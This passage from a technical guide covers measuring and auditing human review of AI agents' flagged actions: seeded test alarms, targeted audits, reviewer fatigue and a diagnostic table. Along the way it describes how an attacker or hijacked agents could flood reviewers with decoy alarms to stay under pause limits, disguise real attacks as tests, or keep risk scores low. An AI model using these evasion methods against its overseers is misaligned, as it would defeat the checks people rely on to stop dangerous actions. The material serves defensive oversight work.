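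The company should decide before the test what counts as a pass. A reasonable standard might be that no severe or irreversible action runs without a human decision, and that normal work resumes within a day after someone cuts off the source of the flood. The tester should also record how long it takes anyone to notice the flood, since 20 extra alarms a day about the payroll database may be less obvious than a burst of 1,000.

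After each repair, the tester should adapt the decoys to the new rules, as the attacking program did in the simulation by Shah and colleagues. For example, if the company pauses any agent that sends 10 alarms in a day, the tester should next send nine from each of 111 agents.

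## Checking for missed alarms and inattentive reviewers in operation

Once the trigger is running, the company has to keep checking that dangerous actions reach reviewers and that reviewers stop them. Most dashboards show the number of alarms, the time per review and the approval rate. These figures can look just as good when the trigger isn't working.

### Why the usual dashboard misleads

Suppose the example company's agents improve until only three of their 10,000 daily actions are dangerous, and reviewers still catch 90% of the dangerous actions they see. Suppose instead that the agents stay the same, but the reviewers' catch rate falls to 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers.

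| | Safer agents, attentive reviewers | Same agents, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 109 | 119 |
| Approval rate | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Dangerous actions that get through | 1.4 | 18.4 |

A manager who saw only the first two rows could not tell these situations apart. Reviews could also get faster because prompts are clearer or because people have stopped reading them. Alarms could become less frequent because the detector has improved or because an attacker has raised the threshold.

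The system's own accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Counting human reviews shows how much attention the alarms get, but not what people miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them. The unreviewed transcripts might contain many serious problems or none.

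*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often reviewers override a machine with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine that is sometimes wrong isn't really reviewing it. For this, the company needs to know how many alarms are true, which it can estimate by having a second, rested person reread some of the alarms that reviewers approved. About one approved alarm in 93 is dangerous if reviewers catch 90% of dangerous actions, and about one in 12 if they catch 13.6%. Rereading 50 approved alarms would therefore reveal about four dangerous actions if reviewers had stopped paying attention, but usually none or one if they hadn't.

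### Seeded test alarms

Airports have used seeded tests for decades. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags a threat, the system immediately shows that the image was a test, and the screener checks the bag again without it.

The best evidence that these tests measure something useful comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

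However, screeners detected 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected images. Seeded tests are therefore better for comparing catch rates between months or groups of reviewers than for predicting how many real dangers will get through.

The example company could make test alarms by copying past incidents and changing details such as the file names. The system must block a test action even if the reviewer approves it. It should also tell the reviewer that it was a test right after the decision, so nobody spends ten minutes warning the agent's owner. Agents must not be able to mark their own actions as tests, or a hijacked agent could disguise a real attack as a test.

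With six tests a day, the company would have 120 results after 20 working days. If reviewers caught 80% of them, the standard error would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 120) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

The true catch rate on such tests would then probably be between 73% and 87%. This range is too wide to detect a small decline within a month, but a collapse would be obvious much sooner. Suppose the company investigates whenever reviewers catch two or fewer of a day's six tests. With a true catch rate of 80%, this would happen by chance on about one working day in 60. If the rate fell to 13.6%, there would be a 96% chance of an investigation on the first day.

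Six tests use 5% of the attention budget. If they replace the lowest-scoring alarms, reviewers will stop about 0.15 fewer dangerous actions a day, or one fewer every seven working days. At the $240 price of attention, the tests cost about $1,400 a day. That is expensive, but without the tests the company might not notice if the catch rate fell enough to let through several more dangerous actions every day.

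### How tests affect reviewers

Tests also make dangerous cases less rare. Six tests a day would raise the dangerous share of what reviewers see from 9.8% to about 14%. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 people, Becker and colleagues found that adding known targets raised detection of the real ones from 68% to 76%, largely because participants less often failed to look at the target. Since the benefit is mostly limited to the kinds of target used in the tests, the company should include every serious kind of danger it can anticipate, even kinds it has never seen in operation.

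Feedback on tests is useful, but feedback on every case may do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but not reliably worse at telling targets from other items. The shift was larger when they learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because most of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be inflated. Still, it seems sensible to tell reviewers about each test they miss, but not to tell them they were right every time they approve a harmless action.

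Reviewers can also raise their catch rate by refusing more actions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added images with known targets, raising the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of its two experiments, participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms, so they were no better at telling images with targets from those without. The company should track how many harmless actions reviewers refuse, either by having someone recheck a sample of refusals or by adding known harmless cases to the tests.

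### When reviewers recognise the tests

A test is misleading if reviewers can recognize it by something other than the danger. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied images that looked artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in a tray. About one image in six had such a flaw, which made the threat easier to find. The researchers estimated that without these flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7%, a small difference.

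Test alarms for agents could be much easier to recognise. A reviewer might notice that every test came from an agent with no work history, or arrived exactly on the hour, and in a team of two the other reviewer would soon know too. Reviewers might also remember particular tests. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the detection rate for projected images rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell how much of this came from greater skill and how much from familiarity. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

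The company can check whether reviewers recognize reused tests by comparing their catch rates on new and reused ones. If reviewers catch 95% of the reused tests but only 75% of the new ones, 75% is the better estimate. Practice can also raise scores. When Dissanayake and colleagues had people oversee a coding agent in two rounds, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. A new reviewer's first few tests may therefore poorly predict their later performance.

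Some tests should measure how much reviewers depend on the pre-screener. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that lets its people's skills fade because its automated checker is so good. The people and the checker together detect 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, the people initially detect only 21.5%, compared with 75% at an organisation that kept its people in practice because its checker was weaker. These figures depend on assumed rates of learning and forgetting, but the company can measure its own reviewers' detection rates. It could hide the pre-screener's verdict on some tests and label others "probably harmless" when they aren't. If reviewers caught few of the tests with hidden verdicts, that would suggest they had lost skills. If they caught far fewer of the mislabelled ones, that would suggest they were following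 the label.

Finally, tests placed in the reviewers' queue can't show whether real dangers reach it. To check that, the company needs something like an airport's covert tests. It could have an agent attempt dangerous actions on dummy data and send each one through the trigger and every later check. At the usual threshold of 2.3, about 52% of these attempts should fail. A hundred attempts would measure that share to within about five percentage points, provided the attempts had risk scores similar to those of real dangerous actions.

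### Auditing the cases nobody saw

Covert tests include only dangers that someone has thought of. To find others, people have to examine actions that the trigger let through. They can do this afterward, when no agent is waiting and the consequences may already be visible. These audits also give the trigger evidence it would never get from reviewed cases alone.

Random audits find few of the dangerous actions that the trigger misses. Of the 9,881 actions a day that the trigger doesn't defer, about 8.4 are dangerous, or one in roughly 1,200. With 20 audits a day, the company would find a dangerous action about every 60 working days, even if auditors never missed any.

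Finding nothing is also weak evidence of safety. If a share *p* of actions is dangerous, the chance that *n* random audits find none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, after *n* clean audits we can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous actions is below 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,200 clean audits, the rate could still be as high as 0.25%, or 25 a day. If auditors recognise only 80% of dangerous actions, the limit rises to 31 a day.

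Auditing riskier actions more often is more efficient. The table divides the undeferred actions by risk score and compares 1,200 random audits with 1,200 concentrated on the higher scores.

| Risk score | Actions a day | Dangerous actions a day | Random audits | Targeted audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.3 | 565 | 5.2 | 69 | 400 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 2,415 | 2.7 | 293 | 500 |
| Below 0.5 | 6,901 | 0.5 | 838 | 300 |
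| Dangerous actions found | | | 1.0 | 4.3 |

The targeted sample should find about four times as many dangerous actions. But it contains far too many high-scoring actions to represent the whole, so the company has to reweight the results. Suppose auditors find four dangerous actions in the top band, one in the middle and none in the bottom. The estimate for all undeferred actions is

(4 ÷ 400) × 565 + (1 ÷ 500) × 2,415 + 0 ≈ 10.5 a day

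Without reweighting, five dangerous actions in 1,200 audits would suggest 41 a day, about four times too many.

Targeted audits are also more precise, with a standard error of about 5.6 dangerous actions a day compared with 8.3 for random audits. That error is still large relative to the true figure of 8.4, so audits of this size are more useful for discovering what kinds of danger the trigger misses than for estimating how many dangerous actions it misses.

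Dangerous actions are hardest to rule out in the bottom band. By the rule of three, 300 clean audits there are compatible with as many as 69 dangerous actions a day. The estimate of 0.5 depends on the assumed bell curve, and it would be badly wrong if an attacker had learned to keep scores low. The company should therefore always keep sampling some low-scoring actions.

Severity and novelty should also affect the chance of an audit. If the trigger uses a single threshold of 2.3, auditing an undeferred action on live customer systems uncovers, on average, about 100 times as much potential harm as auditing any other undeferred action. Actions of a kind nobody has reviewed deserve extra attention because their scores may be meaningless. The company can give each action its own chance of selection and count each dangerous one it finds as 1 ÷ that chance, so a dangerous action with a one in 50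 chance would count as 50. Every action needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out dangerous actions that could never be selected.

The alarms that a pre-screener clears are worth auditing separately. With the threshold at 1.5, the pre-screener in the example clears about 600 alarms a day, including 2.5 for dangerous actions, or about one in 240. Auditing one of these alarms would therefore be five times as likely to find a dangerous action as auditing a random undeferred action at the usual threshold.

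### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

A reviewer may be excellent in the morning and careless by late afternoon, and an average catch rate can hide that change. The learning-to-defer method from Mou and colleagues is designed to track such changes.

One of the two versions learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a session, such as the thirtieth case. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from case to case. The network also takes as input whether the person's last checked answer was right.

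In the first experiment, simulated experts labelled everyday pictures, and each expert's accuracy changed over time as one of three real people's had. One of these people was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. With that expert, both versions raised the accuracy of person and system together from 90.4% to almost 94%. With the other two experts, the gains were about two percentage points and one percentage point. Replaying the three people's actual answers gave similar results, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

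Another experiment used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired during each working day and partly recovered at midday. The system's average score for telling X-rays with a given finding from those without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a third experiment, on hateful and offensive tweets, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

Knowing whether the person had recently been right helped surprisingly little. Without that information, the second version lost at most 0.36 points in the picture experiment. Most of its advantage came from learning when in a session people tend to get worse. Knowing recent results helped more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but still added no more than about 0.6 points.

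These gains probably overstate what a company should expect. Mou and colleagues chose the three people from 2,571 because their accuracy changed clearly, and only 18 of the 2,571 declined by more than ten points. They also exaggerated the changes in the radiologist's performance to make the methods easier to compare. The simulated experts' accuracy depended only on time, whereas a tired person may do worse mainly on difficult cases. The recurrent version sometimes did worse than ordinary learning to defer when sessions ran longer than those in training.

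For the example company, the most useful step is to learn how the catch rate changes over the day, which seeded tests can show without any new deferral method. Six tests a day, spread evenly over five hours of reviewing, would give about 290 results for each hour after a year, enough to measure each hour's catch rate to within 2.4 points. The company could then schedule breaks before the usual decline. Breaks may need to be frequent, because CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of airport test data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The initial drop was just 2%, but the decline accelerated as the shift went on.

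If the system has stopped deferring to someone, tests can also show when they have recovered, without putting a real case at risk.

Judging individual reviewers takes much longer than finding a daily pattern. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before test scores have consequences for a screener, meaning at least 80% of the variation between people's scores reflects real differences. Reaching that level at their airport took an average of 214 tests per person. At three tests a day, each of the company's reviewers would need about 71 working days. Until then, a poor score is a reason to offer a break or look at the missed cases, but not to discipline anyone.

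### Which signs call for which response

No single measure shows what has gone wrong. A growing backlog, for example, could mean that the company needs more reviewers or that someone is flooding the queue. The table combines the catch rate on seeded tests with three other signs.

| Catch rate on tests | Backlog | Audit findings | Alarm sources | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls on busy days and recovers on quiet ones | Short, because reviewers hurry | Little danger just below the threshold | Usual mix | Tighten the trigger so it defers fewer cases |
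| Steady | Growing | Much danger just below the threshold | Usual mix | Add reviewers |
| Steady | Short | More danger than expected among cleared alarms | Usual mix | Improve the pre-screener, and pass on more alarms until it is better |
| Falling, perhaps for only one kind of alarm | Often growing suddenly | Danger among the overflow, or below a threshold that has recently risen | A few busy sources, many new ones, or a surge in one kind of alarm | Investigate flooding |
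| Low even on quiet days | Short | No change | Usual mix | Improve prompts and training, and refuse deferred actions unless a reviewer gives a reason to allow them |

The company should rule out flooding first, because tightening the trigger during a flood may suppress the alarm the attacker wanted to hide. While someone investigates, the system should hold severe actions and stop raising the threshold automatically. Investigators should look at alarms by kind as well as in total, since a small flood of one kind, such as alarms from the payroll decoys, could be hard to spot in the total.

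If the alarms are genuine, the choice between raising the trigger threshold and adding staff depends on how much the higher threshold would improve the catch rate. If reviewers were catching 80% of the dangerous actions they saw at a threshold of 2.3, they would have to catch at least 86% at 2.4 to stop as many, because they would see fewer.

At six a day, routine tests would take about 100 working days to confirm such an improvement, because reliably telling 80% from 86% requires about 600 tests at each threshold. Running 30 tests a day would cut this to 20 days but use a quarter of the company's attention budget. For a change this small, it may be better to hire another reviewer. At the current price of attention, that would be worthwhile even if the catch rate stayed at 80%.
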